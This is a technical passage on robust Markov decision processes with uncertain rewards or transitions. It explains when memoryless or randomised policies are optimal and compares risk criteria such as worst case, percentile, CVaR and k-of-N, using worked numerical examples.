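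Compactness ensures that each policy has a least favourable reward function and that some stationary policy attains the best guarantee. Without compactness, the equation between the two classes would still hold with "sup" and "inf" in place of "max" and "min".

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) had stated in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that stationary policies are enough when the reward set is compact and convex. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, so the doctor's set, which contains only $r_1$ and $r_2$, is not convex. Proposition 4.1 still applies to it. Neither result requires a rectangular set, in which each state's rewards can vary independently of the other states' rewards. A planner can therefore include a reward function that makes full doses bad for both fit and frail patients without also including every combination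 of good and bad for the two groups.

Grand-Clément has a related theorem for several MDPs that share their transitions but differ in their rewards. Each policy has a vector of expected returns, with one entry per reward function. Stationary policies can achieve the same set of vectors as history-dependent policies, and every vector in this set is a weighted average of the vectors of stationary deterministic policies.

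### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Grand-Clément's smallest example has one state and two actions. Under $r_1$, the first action pays 1 and the second nothing. Under $r_2$, the payments are reversed. An agent that takes the first action with probability $x$ at every step has an expected return of $x/(1-\gamma)$ under $r_1$ and $(1-x)/(1-\gamma)$ under $r_2$, so its guarantee is

$$\frac{\min\{x,\, 1-x\}}{1-\gamma}.$$

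With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy can earn at most 10. Always taking the same action guarantees only 0, because the other reward function may be the true one. Mixing the two actions equally guarantees 5, the most any policy can guarantee.

An agent that keeps track of time could instead alternate between the actions, which guarantees about 4.74 without any randomness. If there is only one decision, the agent cannot alternate, so randomising is the only way to guarantee a positive expected return. This guarantee applies to the average over the agent's coin tosses, and on any single decision the agent still receives either 1 or 0.

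The doctor can gain from randomising too. The best guarantee among the eight deterministic Markovian policies for the two visits is 2.9, from "reduced first; then full if fit, reduced if frail". Suppose the doctor keeps the rest of this policy but, if the patient is fit at the second visit, gives the full dose with probability 2/3 and the reduced dose with probability 1/3. The expected return then falls from 3.8 to 3.2 under $r_1$ and rises from 2.9 to 3.2 under $r_2$. The guarantee is now 3.2, and no policy of any kind has a higher one.

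The gain has a geometric explanation. The possible visit frequencies form a polytope, which is like a polygon but usually has many dimensions, and stationary deterministic policies sit at its corners. (For the doctor, "fit at visit one" and "fit at visit two" count as separate states.) A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner, so a planner with a known reward function, or one who cares only about the average over a belief, never needs to randomise. The worst case is the smaller of two linear functions, and its maximum may lie between corners. The doctor's best guarantee lies on the line between two deterministic policies, "reduced first; then full if fit, reduced if frail" and "reduced dose at both visits", whose pairs of returns are (3.8, 2.9) and (2.0, 3.8).

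The doctor could also randomise just once, before the first visit, choosing the first of those policies with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, then following the chosen policy throughout. *A property of sequential control processes* (Strauch and Veinott, 1966) shows that for any such initial draw, a single rule that randomises along the way can give every trajectory the same probability. The matching construction then turns that rule into a Markovian one with the same visit frequencies.

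### Where the match stops

Two policies with equal visit frequencies can have different distributions of the realised return. In the up-and-down example, suppose the agent earns 1 for passing through "up" and another 1 for taking $a$ at $m$.

| Total reward | Probability with memory | Probability under the Markovian match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

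Both policies average 1.1, but the policy with memory ends with a total of zero much more often. Its memory compounds good and bad luck, whereas the driver's memory offset them. A planner who wants to avoid a total of zero would therefore prefer the policy without memory, and the theorem does not imply that this planner should be indifferent.

The match also holds only for the starting distribution used to build it. A matching policy would need to take $a$ at $m$ with probability 0.9 if the agent always started in "up", and with probability 0.3 if it always started in "down". So the Markovian policy that is best from one starting state may not be best from another.

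The construction depends on the transition probabilities in the same way. If a random transition moved the agent up with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, the matching probability at $m$ would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 instead of 0.6, so an agent that does not know the transition probabilities cannot tell whether to use 0.78 or 0.6.

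## Why unknown transitions are different

The construction that turns a history-dependent policy into a matching Markovian one requires known transition probabilities. When they are unknown, the states an agent visits provide evidence about them, so an agent with memory can adapt to what it has seen. A policy's visit frequencies also depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so a Markovian policy has no single set of frequencies to match, and the expected return is no longer linear in what the agent doesn't know.

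### One map, two kinds of ignorance

An agent's first action takes it to state L or state R. Both lead to state *m*, where the agent chooses action *a* or action *b*. One action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0.

Suppose first that the transitions are unknown. Under model 1, the opening move always leads to L, and at *m* action *a* leads to a state with reward 1 while *b* leads to a state with reward 0. Under model 2, the opening move always leads to R, and *b*, not *a*, leads to the state with reward 1. An agent that remembers whether it visited L or R knows the model when it reaches *m*, so it can take *a* after L and *b* after R and get reward 1 under both models. A Markovian policy must take *a* at *m* with the same probability $x$ after L and after R. Its expected reward is $x$ under model 1 and $1-x$ under model 2, so it can guarantee at most 1/2.

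Now suppose that the agent knows the transitions but not the rewards. The first move leads to L or R with probability 1/2 each. At *m*, action *a* gives a reward of 1 under $r_1$, and *b* gives a reward of 1 under $r_2$. If a policy with memory takes *a* with probability $x_L$ after L and $x_R$ after R, its expected return is $(x_L + x_R)/2$ under $r_1$ and $1 - (x_L + x_R)/2$ under $r_2$. The two returns add to 1, so this policy cannot guarantee more than 1/2 either.

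| What is unknown | Policy at *m* | Return under the first candidate | Return under the second candidate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | *a* after L, *b* after R | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transitions | Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rewards | *a* after L, *b* after R | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rewards | Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The matching construction copies "*a* after L, *b* after R" by using how often that policy takes *a* at *m*. When only the rewards are unknown, this is half the time, whichever reward function is true. When the transitions are unknown, the policy could take *a* at *m* always (under model 1) or never (under model 2). A copy made for model 1 therefore always takes *a*, and under model 2 it earns 0 where the original earns 1. Each model has a different copy, so an agent that doesn't know the model doesn't know which one to use. Replacing the set of models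 with a belief doesn't help, because at even odds on the two models, every Markovian policy averages 1/2 and the policy with memory averages 1.

### Returns that are not linear

With unknown transitions, the weighted-sum formula for the expected return becomes

$$R(\pi, P) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi,P}(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The visit frequencies now depend on the unknown transition probabilities $P$ and involve products of the probabilities from successive steps. This matters even when there is only one policy to consider. In the doctor's belief, there is a 0.7 chance that the patient tolerates the drug and a 0.3 chance that the patient is sensitive to it. A fit patient given full doses has a 0.8 chance of staying fit through one dose if tolerant and 0.2 if sensitive, so the chance for two doses is 0.64 or 0.04. Averaged over the belief, the chance for two doses is 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.46.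 If the doctor averages the two models first, the chance is 0.62 for one dose and only 0.62² ≈ 0.38 for two.

Averaging the candidate models and solving the resulting MDP maximizes average return when only the rewards are unknown, but not when the transitions are unknown. In their diabetes problem, Chen and Bowling compared the best policy for the average model with a policy aimed at maximizing average return over all the models. The second policy did better on almost the entire range of sampled models.

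The set of achievable returns also loses its simple shape. When MDPs differ only in their rewards, the vectors of expected returns form a polytope, and stationary policies can achieve every point in it (Grand-Clément, Theorem 4.2). This need not be true when the transitions differ. In Grand-Clément's Example 4.4, some policies do better than the stationary ones by using the time step, without a full memory of the past.

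A locked door shows how the time step alone can help. An agent has a red key and a blue key, doesn't know which one fits, and tries one key in each period. Opening the door earns 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. What the agent doesn't know is a transition, namely which key leads from "locked" to "open". If a stationary policy tries the red key with probability $x$ in each period and the red key fits, its expected return is

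$$\frac{x}{1 - 0.9(1-x)} = \frac{x}{0.1 + 0.9x}.$$

| Policy | Return if the red key fits | Return if the blue key fits | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin in every period | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Red first, then blue | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Toss a coin once, then try the other key | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The only stationary deterministic policies are "always red" and "always blue", with return vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any weighted average of those two vectors has entries that add up to 1. Tossing a coin in every period gives a return vector whose entries add up to about 1.8. Theorem 4.2 would rule this out if the two models shared their transitions.

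An agent can follow "red first, then blue" without remembering the past, as long as it knows the time step. No stationary policy can achieve the same returns. To open the door at once whenever the red key fits, a stationary policy must always try red, so it never opens a door that needs the blue key. If the two keys are equally likely to fit, the agent gains nothing from memory, because "red first, then blue" already averages 0.95, the most that a policy with memory can average.

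Memory still improves the worst-case guarantee. A Markovian policy can guarantee about 0.934 by trying red first with probability 0.655 and then alternating between blue and red, starting with blue. The agent that remembers which key it tried guarantees 0.95. No Markovian policy can match that, because its choice after a random first try can't depend on which key the agent tried.

Because $x$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of these returns, even the best stationary policy can be awkward to write down. In Grand-Clément's Example 2.1, an agent again has two ways out of a state. Leaving by the first action is worth 1 and leaving by the second is worth 2, the discount factor is 1/2, and the agent doesn't know how likely each action is to succeed. Equating the returns under the two extreme models gives

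$$x^2 + 2x - 2 = 0,$$

so the best policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.732$. This is an irrational number, although every number in the problem's description is a whole number or a simple fraction.

### How much the agent has to remember

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can use its history, but it needs only the current state, the time step and a count of each transition so far. The probability of a history is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities, and the transition part depends only on how many times each transition occurred, not on the order. Changing the model therefore multiplies the probabilities of all histories with the same final state, time step and transition counts by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. If a new policy averages the old policy's action probabilities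 over these histories, weighted by those proportions, it takes each action in each state at each time step with the same probability as the old policy under every model.

Only transitions with unknown probabilities need a tally, because the others contribute the same factor under every model. If the doctor is unsure only whether a fit patient stays fit after a full dose, it is enough to tally how often such patients stayed fit and how often they turned frail. If the doctor is certain of every transition, there is nothing to tally, and the copy is the Markovian match from the known-transitions case, which depends only on the state and the time step.

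Tallies are much more compact than full histories over long horizons but only slightly more compact over short ones, because a few transitions can't occur in many different orders. Chen and Bowling let the policy depend on the full history when transitions are uncertain, so a problem the size of their diabetes example has 6,813 decision points instead of the 27 in a Markovian policy. The total is 9 + 243 + 6,561, because there are 9 possible first states and each later decision multiplies the number of histories by 27 (3 actions times 9 next states). A fourth decision would add 177,147 decision points to the history-dependent policy and 9 to the Markovian one.

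Chen and Bowling argue that this growth is tolerable when there are few decisions, as in some medical treatments. They cite CATIE, a trial of schizophrenia treatments with two decisions, and STAR\*D, a trial of depression treatments with three. Their algorithm takes longer to run as the number of decisions grows, and would be impractical for a problem with ten or twenty.

### Making memory unnecessary again

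In the problem with L and R, memory helps because each model links where the opening move leads to which action is right at *m*. Suppose instead that the set of possible models contained all four combinations of "opening move leads to L or R" and "*a* or *b* is the right action at *m*". Either action could then still be right at *m* after the agent passed through L, and a policy with memory could again guarantee only 1/2.

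The set of four models is rectangular, because each state's transition probabilities can vary independently of the other states'. Grand-Clément shows that, if a rectangular set is also convex and compact, some stationary policy has the best guarantee among all policies, including those with memory. The argument treats planning as a game against an imaginary adversary who picks the least favourable transitions from the set $\mathcal{P}$:

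$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_H} \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P) \;\le\; \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_H} R(\pi,P) \;=\; \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \max_{\pi \in \Pi_S} R(\pi,P) \;=\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_S} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P).$$

1. The inequality holds because an agent that sees the adversary's choice before committing to a policy cannot do worse than one that commits first.
2. The first equality holds because, once the agent has seen $P$, it faces an ordinary MDP, in which memory is of no use.
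3. The last equality says that the order of the two choices doesn't matter. This is the hard step. The return as a whole doesn't meet the conditions of the standard minimax theorems, but in a rectangular set the adversary can choose separately for each state, and each state's own problem does meet them.

The left side is the guarantee with memory and the right side is the best stationary policy's guarantee, so memory cannot improve the guarantee.

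Convexity is necessary too. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent returns to a crossroads at every second step and takes one of two roads. One always leads to G, where the agent earns 1, and the other to B, where it earns nothing. The agent doesn't know which is which. Only the transitions at the crossroads are uncertain, so the set of two models is rectangular, but it isn't convex. An agent with memory can choose at random on its first visit, see where the road leads, and go to G every time afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees an expected return of about 4.29. The best stationary policy tosses a coin on every visit and guarantees about 2.37, and letting the policy depend on the time step doesn't raise that figure.

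To make the set convex, let the first road lead to G with any probability $p$ from 0 to 1 and the second road with probability $1-p$. The set now includes the model with $p = 1/2$, in which both roads are equally good. The agent then has nothing useful to learn, and every policy earns 2.37. So no policy, with or without memory, can guarantee more than that.

A planner can also let the transitions vary independently for each action as well as each state. Grand-Clément shows that some stationary deterministic policy is then optimal, even if the set of possible transitions isn't convex. At the crossroads, however, such a set includes a model in which both roads lead to B.

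| Possible transitions at the crossroads | Best guarantee with memory | Best guarantee of a stationary policy |
|---|---|---|
| One road always leads to G and the other to B | 4.29 | 2.37 |
| The roads lead to G with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Each road's chance of leading to G varies separately | 0 | 0 |

The best stationary policy is no better in the second row. Memory no longer improves the guarantee because the planner has added models that the agent may know to be impossible. Memory can still increase the return under other models, but with the added models the guarantee doesn't reflect this. Suppose the agent repeats its last road if it led to G and switches if it didn't. From the second visit on, it reaches G with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 1/2 when $p = 1/2$ and more than 1/2 for every other value. This policy has the same guarantee of 2.37 as tossing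 a coin and a higher return under every model but one. The theorem implies that some stationary policy has the best guarantee, so a planner who cares only about the guarantee doesn't need memory, but one who also cares about the return under other models should use it.

Rectangular sets are often unrealistic because many uncertain quantities affect several states together. In the diabetes problem, Chen and Bowling represent differences in patients' insulin sensitivity with one random factor for the whole MDP. A rectangular set would allow the same patient to be very sensitive in one state and barely sensitive in the next. Planners cannot in general avoid this by finding a milder condition. Grand-Clément proves that, in MDPs with at least two states and two actions, rectangular sets are the only convex compact sets that guarantee, for all rewards and discount factors, a single policy that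 is optimal from every starting distribution. A particular problem may still be easy without a rectangular set.

Another way to make memory unnecessary is to assume that the transition parameters are drawn afresh and independently on each visit to a state. The agent then learns nothing about the next draw from earlier ones, and Markovian policies suffice, as Chen and Bowling mention in a footnote. The assumption may be reasonable for a road whose condition depends on the day's weather, but it suits a patient's constitution badly, because it implies that a patient who tolerated the drug last month is no more likely than anyone else to tolerate it this month. The chance of staying fit through two full doses would then be 0.38 instead of 0.46. Chen and Bowling consider it more natural for the parameters to stay fixed.

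### Long-run averages

An agent usually loses some reward at the start while it learns, and in the discounted crossroads problem it loses half the reward on its first visit. If the objective is instead the average reward per step over an unlimited future, that loss doesn't affect the average. After that visit, an agent with memory earns 1 on every second step, for an average of 1/2, while the best stationary policy guarantees 1/4.

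Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, study this long-run setting for rectangular sets. They distinguish between an adversary who can change the transitions in response to the history and one who must choose them once and keep them. Their main tool is a robust Bellman equation, which relates each state's value to the values of its possible next states and to a single average reward shared by all starting states. If the equation has a solution, stationary policies do as well as history-dependent ones against an adversary who can respond to the history. At the crossroads, such an adversary could swap the roads between visits, so remembering the last visit would not help.

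When the adversary must fix the transitions, a stationary policy is not always optimal, and a history-dependent policy can earn more. Wang and Si give a test for when a stationary policy is still optimal. It applies when the sets of choices are compact and, whichever stationary policy one side fixes, the other can still get from any state to any other. A stationary policy is then optimal exactly when the equation gives the same average reward whichever side chooses first. At the crossroads with two possible models, the average is 1/4 if the agent chooses first and 1/2 if the adversary does, so no stationary policy is optimal. If $p$ can take any value from 0 to 1, both averages are 1/4 and tossing a coin is optimal.

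### When rewards and transitions are both unknown

If a belief links the rewards to the unknown transitions, the agent's history is evidence about both. In this joint belief, for example, patients who tolerate the drug well are also more likely to benefit from it:

| | $r_1$ (the full dose works much better) | $r_2$ (side effects matter more) |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant patient | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sensitive patient | 0.1 | 0.2 |

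The overall belief in $r_1$ is 0.7, and so is the belief that the patient is tolerant. Suppose the patient receives a full dose and stays fit, which has probability 0.8 for a tolerant patient and 0.2 for a sensitive one. The belief in $r_1$ becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.50}{0.62} \approx 0.81.$$

If the patient becomes frail instead, it falls to 0.20/0.38 ≈ 0.53. The doctor has seen no reward, but the patient's state is evidence about tolerance, which is in turn evidence about the reward function.

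The new information can change the treatment. For a frail patient at the second and last visit, the full dose is better on average if the belief in $r_1$ is above 0.6. A patient who turned frail after a full dose should therefore get the reduced dose, which averages 0.53 against 0.16 for the full one. Now suppose that a reduced dose is equally likely to turn tolerant and sensitive patients frail. For a patient who turned frail after a reduced dose, the belief in $r_1$ is still 0.7, so the full dose is better, averaging 1.2 against 0.7. The two patients are in the same state at the same visit, but their best doses differ because they received different doses before. The first full dose is also partly a test, so the doctor may gain from choosing a dose for what it reveals, even though the rewards remain hidden.

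Joint uncertainty also makes it harder to evaluate a policy. According to Grand-Clément's Proposition 4.3, finding the worst-case return of even one policy can be NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. He credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. He also adapts an argument from Joel Goh and coauthors to show that uncertain transitions alone can cause the same difficulty.

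In that argument, the states are $n$ towns and the agent has only one action, so it has no decision to make. It starts in its home town and earns 1 whenever it is there. The adversary chooses the probabilities of travelling along the existing roads, subject to one restriction: for each town, the probabilities of arriving from all the towns must add up to 1. The average time to return home is then at most $n$ steps. To keep the agent's return low, the adversary wants it to come home as rarely as possible, and the return can never fall below

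$$1 + \gamma^{n} + \gamma^{2n} + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}}.$$

The adversary can reach this minimum only if the agent can always take exactly $n$ steps to get home, which requires a round trip that visits every town once. For ten towns and a discount factor of 0.9, the minimum is about 1.54. Computing the worst-case value would therefore show whether a road map allows such a trip. Deciding this is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

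The restriction on arrivals links the towns, because a higher chance of reaching a town from one place requires a lower chance from others. The set is therefore not rectangular. For a compact rectangular set, evaluating a stationary policy means solving an MDP in which the adversary picks the transitions state by state, and standard methods apply if each choice is easy to compute. If only the rewards are uncertain, evaluating a policy does not require a rectangular set. The policy's visit frequencies are fixed, so finding the worst case means minimising a linear function over the reward set.

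## Criteria for judging a policy against an unknown reward

Different policies can be best under different robust criteria, even when the belief is the same. In the table below, an agent chooses once among actions *a*, *b* and *c*. Three reward functions (not the doctor's) are possible.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return under $r_1$ (probability 0.5) | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Return under $r_2$ (probability 0.4) | 6 | 5 | 2 |
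| Return under $r_3$ (probability 0.1) | −20 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | **5.4** | 4.5 | 2 |
| Return guaranteed with probability 0.9 | **6** | 5 | 2 |
| Average over the worst 20% of the belief (CVaR) | −7 | **2.5** | 2 |
| Worst case | −20 | 0 | **2** |

Randomising among the actions would not raise the best score in any row. Every mixture does at least as well under $r_1$ as under $r_2$, and at least as well under $r_2$ as under $r_3$, so its score is the weighted average of its actions' scores.

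All four criteria apply to expected returns, so they ignore chance variation between individual trajectories. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) considers this suitable when results are summed over many instances, such as the inventory costs of many kinds of item, because chance variation tends to cancel out in the total.

### What each criterion protects against

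The *mean* criterion averages the returns over the belief $b$. It reduces the problem to an ordinary MDP with the average reward function $\bar r$, because a return is a sum of rewards weighted by visit frequencies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim b}\big[R(\pi,r)\big]=\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,\bar r(s,a)=R(\pi,\bar r),\qquad \bar r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim b}\big[r(s,a)\big].$$

Under the mean criterion, two beliefs with the same average reward function lead to the same plan, however widely the reward functions within each belief differ. Action *a* would score the same 5.4 if its return were certain to be 5.4. Reward uncertainty therefore changes the plan only if the criterion is not linear in the returns. Maximizing the mean doesn't protect against a bad reward function when good ones make up for it, so it leads to *a*.

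The *worst case* over a reward set $\mathcal{R}$ is

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} R(\pi,r).$$

The worst-case criterion gives a guarantee that holds whichever reward function in the set is true. Action *c* gives a reward of 2 under all three reward functions, and neither of the other actions can guarantee that much. The criterion does not work if the belief is Gaussian (a bell curve), because rewards can then be arbitrarily low, and every policy whose value depends on the uncertain rewards has a worst case of minus infinity. Chen and Bowling therefore consider a worst-case analysis meaningful only when the possible values are bounded.

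The *percentile criterion* accepts a probability $\epsilon$ that the return will fall short, and maximises the return guaranteed the rest of the time:

$$\max\big\{y:\ \Pr\nolimits_{r\sim b}\big(R(\pi,r)\ge y\big)\ge 1-\epsilon\big\}.$$

Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that $\epsilon=0$ gives the worst case and $\epsilon=0.5$ the median, and that small values such as 0.05 are common. In effect, the planner may discard reward functions with a total probability of up to $\epsilon$ and then apply the worst case to the rest. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the planner can discard $r_3$, and the lowest remaining return of *a* is 6. If $\epsilon$ is even slightly below 0.1, the planner must keep $r_3$, and the choice changes from *a* to *c*. No value of $\epsilon$ selects *b*, although *b* has a fairly high mean and never loses anything.

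*CVaR* averages the returns over the worst fraction $q$ of the belief. The worst 20% for action *a* consists of $r_3$, which has probability 0.1, and a further 0.1 from $r_2$, so its score is (0.1 × −20 + 0.1 × 6)/0.2 = −7. The same calculation for *b* gives (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 5)/0.2 = 2.5. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard formula that avoids sorting the returns:

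$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(\pi)=\max_{y}\left(y-\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim b}\big[\max\{y-R(\pi,r),\,0\}\big]\right).$$

The number $y$ is a cut-off, and the expectation measures how far returns fall below it on average. For *b* the best cut-off is 5, which gives 5 − (0.1 × 5)/0.2 = 2.5. CVaR protects against a bad tail and reflects both its probability and severity. A planner who averages over less than the worst sixth of the belief would choose *c*, one who averages over more than about the worst 82% would choose *a*, and anyone in between would choose *b*.

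The *k-of-N criterion* replaces the fixed fraction with a random sample. It draws $N$ reward functions from the belief, sorts the policy's returns from lowest to highest, and averages the lowest $k$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_{(i)}(\pi)\right],$$

where $R_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest return in the sample and the expectation is over repeated sampling. The 1-of-1 criterion is the mean. With 1-of-5, the probability that none of the five draws is $r_3$ is $0.9^5\approx0.59$, so *b* scores 5 × 0.59 ≈ 2.95, ahead of *c* at 2 and *a* at about −4.5. Larger samples are more likely to include $r_3$, and from 1-of-9 onwards the criterion prefers *c*. The planner can therefore move gradually from the mean towards the worst case by changing two whole numbers. The criterion also requires nothing of the belief except a way to draw samples from it.

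### Percentile optimisation

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied the percentile criterion for uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions, and found that its difficulty depends heavily on the form of the belief. For a general reward belief, the problem is NP-hard. In slides on the joint work, *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*, Mannor (2007) states that it is NP-hard even when the transitions are known, and Chen and Bowling add that it remains hard even with a small fixed horizon.

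One difficulty is that the planner must choose which part of the belief to discard. With 100 equally likely reward functions and $\epsilon=0.1$, there are about 17 trillion ways to discard ten of them. This count does not prove that the problem is computationally hard, since an algorithm might not need to check every choice.

The planner does not have to make that choice if the rewards of all state-action pairs are jointly Gaussian, with mean vector $\bar r$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The matrix describes how uncertain each reward is and how strongly the errors in different rewards are correlated. The visit frequencies also form a vector, $\mu$. The objective then follows in a few steps.

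1. The expected return under $r$ is the weighted sum $\mu^{\top}r$. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is Gaussian, here with mean $\mu^{\top}\bar r$ and variance $\mu^{\top}\Sigma\mu$.
2. A Gaussian quantity falls below its mean by more than $z_{1-\epsilon}$ standard deviations with probability $\epsilon$. The multiplier $z_{1-\epsilon}$ is about 1.28 for a 90% guarantee, 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%.
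3. The highest return that the policy reaches with probability $1-\epsilon$ is therefore its mean minus $z_{1-\epsilon}$ standard deviations.

The planner maximises this over all visit frequencies that satisfy the balance equation used earlier for stationary policies:

$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\ \ \mu^{\top}\bar r\;-\;z_{1-\epsilon}\sqrt{\mu^{\top}\Sigma\mu}$$

This is a *second-order cone programme*, a problem with a linear objective in which some constraints limit the length of a vector. Here the vector is $\Sigma^{1/2}\mu$, and its length is the standard deviation. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. Mannor notes that leaving out the second term gives the problem of a planner who ignores the uncertainty. The method requires $\epsilon\le0.5$. Above that, the multiplier is negative, so the planner would seek uncertainty and the problem would no longer be convex.

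Because the reward function is drawn once, an error in one reward recurs on every visit. Taking the same uncertain action twice doubles the standard deviation of the return, whereas two independent errors of the same size would raise it by a factor of only 1.41. This gives the planner a reason to spread its visits across actions. Suppose two actions have uncertain rewards with mean 10, standard deviation 4 and independent errors. If the agent always takes one of them, its expected return is at least 10 − 1.28 × 4 ≈ 4.9 with probability 0.9. Choosing between them with a fair coin reduces the standard deviation of the expected return to 2.83 and raises that bound to about 6.4. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the coin would make no difference.

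Mannor's test problem is a machine that wears out through 50 states and that the owner can repair. Most of the large costs have mean 130 and variance 1, but one has mean 100 and variance 800. Taken by itself, the cost with mean 100 has a 0.1 probability of exceeding 136, while a cost with mean 130 has the same probability of exceeding only about 131. A planner who looks only at averages ignores this risk and finds the cost with mean 100 attractive.

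### Weighting all percentiles

Chen and Bowling put these criteria into one family. Let $y_\pi(\eta)$ be the policy's return at percentile $\eta$ of the belief, counted from the bottom, so that $y_\pi(0.1)$ is the return it reaches with probability 0.9. A criterion in the family averages these returns with weights $w(\eta)$ that total 1:

$$\int_0^1 w(\eta)\,y_\pi(\eta)\,d\eta.$$

(In the constraint that they print, $y(\eta)$ is the return reached with probability $\eta$, not $1-\eta$. The version here fits their own description of $\eta=0.1$ as the 10th percentile and $\eta=0$ as the worst case.)

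| Criterion | Weight on percentile $\eta$ |
|---|---|
| Mean | The same on every percentile |
| Worst case | All on $\eta=0$ |
| Percentile criterion | All on $\eta=\epsilon$ |
| CVaR | $1/q$ up to $\eta=q$, then zero |
| k-of-N | $N/k$ times the probability that at most $k-1$ of the other $N-1$ draws fall below $\eta$ |

The k-of-N weight at percentile $\eta$ is proportional to the probability that a draw there is among the $k$ worst, meaning that at most $k-1$ of the other draws are worse. For $k=1$ the weight is $N(1-\eta)^{N-1}$. The 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 criteria both use the worst fifth of their sample and put a weight of 5 on the lowest percentile. Under 1-of-5, the weight falls to 3.3 at the 10th percentile and 0.31 at the median, compared with about 4.9 and practically zero under 10-of-50. As $N$ grows with $k/N$ fixed, the weight approaches the step function of CVaR.

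Their Theorem 3 shows that a planner can approximate the best policy efficiently if the weight never rises from lower to higher percentiles and the weights form a density made of finitely many pieces, none of which changes too steeply. When rewards are uncertain and transitions are known, the algorithm succeeds with high probability for any form of belief, and its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, the horizon and the required accuracy.

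The mean, CVaR and k-of-N all have weights that never rise as the percentile increases. The worst case also meets this condition, but its weight is a single point instead of a density, and other methods handle it. A single percentile $\epsilon$ above zero violates the condition because its weight is zero below $\epsilon$ and then jumps. For example, a planner who optimizes the 10th percentile ignores the 5th.

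Requiring that the weights never rise from the lowest return to the highest helps because it makes the score *concave* in the visit frequencies, meaning that a mixture never scores below the weighted average of its parts' scores. A planner who keeps improving a concave score cannot get stuck at a policy that is only locally best. To see why the score is concave, suppose the belief consists of equally likely reward functions, and consider every way of assigning a fixed list of weights to them. The weighted total is lowest when the largest weight goes to the policy's lowest return, the next largest to its second lowest, and so on. The criterion assigns the weights in this order, so its score is the minimum over all assignments. Each assignment gives a score that is linear in the visit frequencies, and the minimum of linear functions is concave.

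The percentile criterion lacks this property. Suppose there are ten equally likely reward functions. Action *d* yields −10 under one of them and 5 under the rest, and action *e* does the same, except that its −10 falls under a different reward function.

| Policy | Return guaranteed with probability 0.9 | CVaR over the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Always *d* | 5 | −10 |
| Always *e* | 5 | −10 |
| *d* or *e* with equal probability | −2.5 | −2.5 |

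The even mixture yields −2.5 under both bad reward functions. Their total probability is 0.2, which is too much to discard, so the guarantee falls by 7.5 even though the largest possible loss is only a quarter as large. A planner who moved gradually from *d* to *e* would see the score fall and then recover. Chen and Bowling describe the same defect in financial terms, noting that value at risk can make a combined portfolio look riskier than the sum of its parts.

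The theorem shows only that non-increasing weights are sufficient. Chen and Bowling conjecture that some form of the condition is also necessary. The percentile criterion is tractable when the belief is restricted to be Gaussian, but this does not contradict the conjecture, because the theorem allows any belief.

### Uncertainty about the belief

A planner may have only a rough idea of the probabilities. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, represent this with a sequence of sets, each containing the one before, and assign each set a confidence level. A belief is admissible if it gives each set a probability of at least its confidence level. The planner maximises the expected return under the worst admissible belief.

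For rewards, the worst belief is easy to find. Let the sets be $\mathcal{R}_1\subseteq\dots\subseteq\mathcal{R}_n$, with probability at least $\lambda_i$ that the true reward function lies in $\mathcal{R}_i$, and let $\lambda_0=0$ and $\lambda_n=1$. An adversary must put a probability of at least $\lambda_1$ inside the smallest set, so it puts exactly that much on the policy's least favourable reward function there. It puts a further $\lambda_2-\lambda_1$ on the least favourable member of the next set, and continues outwards:

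$$\min_{b\ \text{admissible}}\mathbb{E}_{r\sim b}\big[R(\pi,r)\big]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\lambda_i-\lambda_{i-1})\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_i}R(\pi,r).$$

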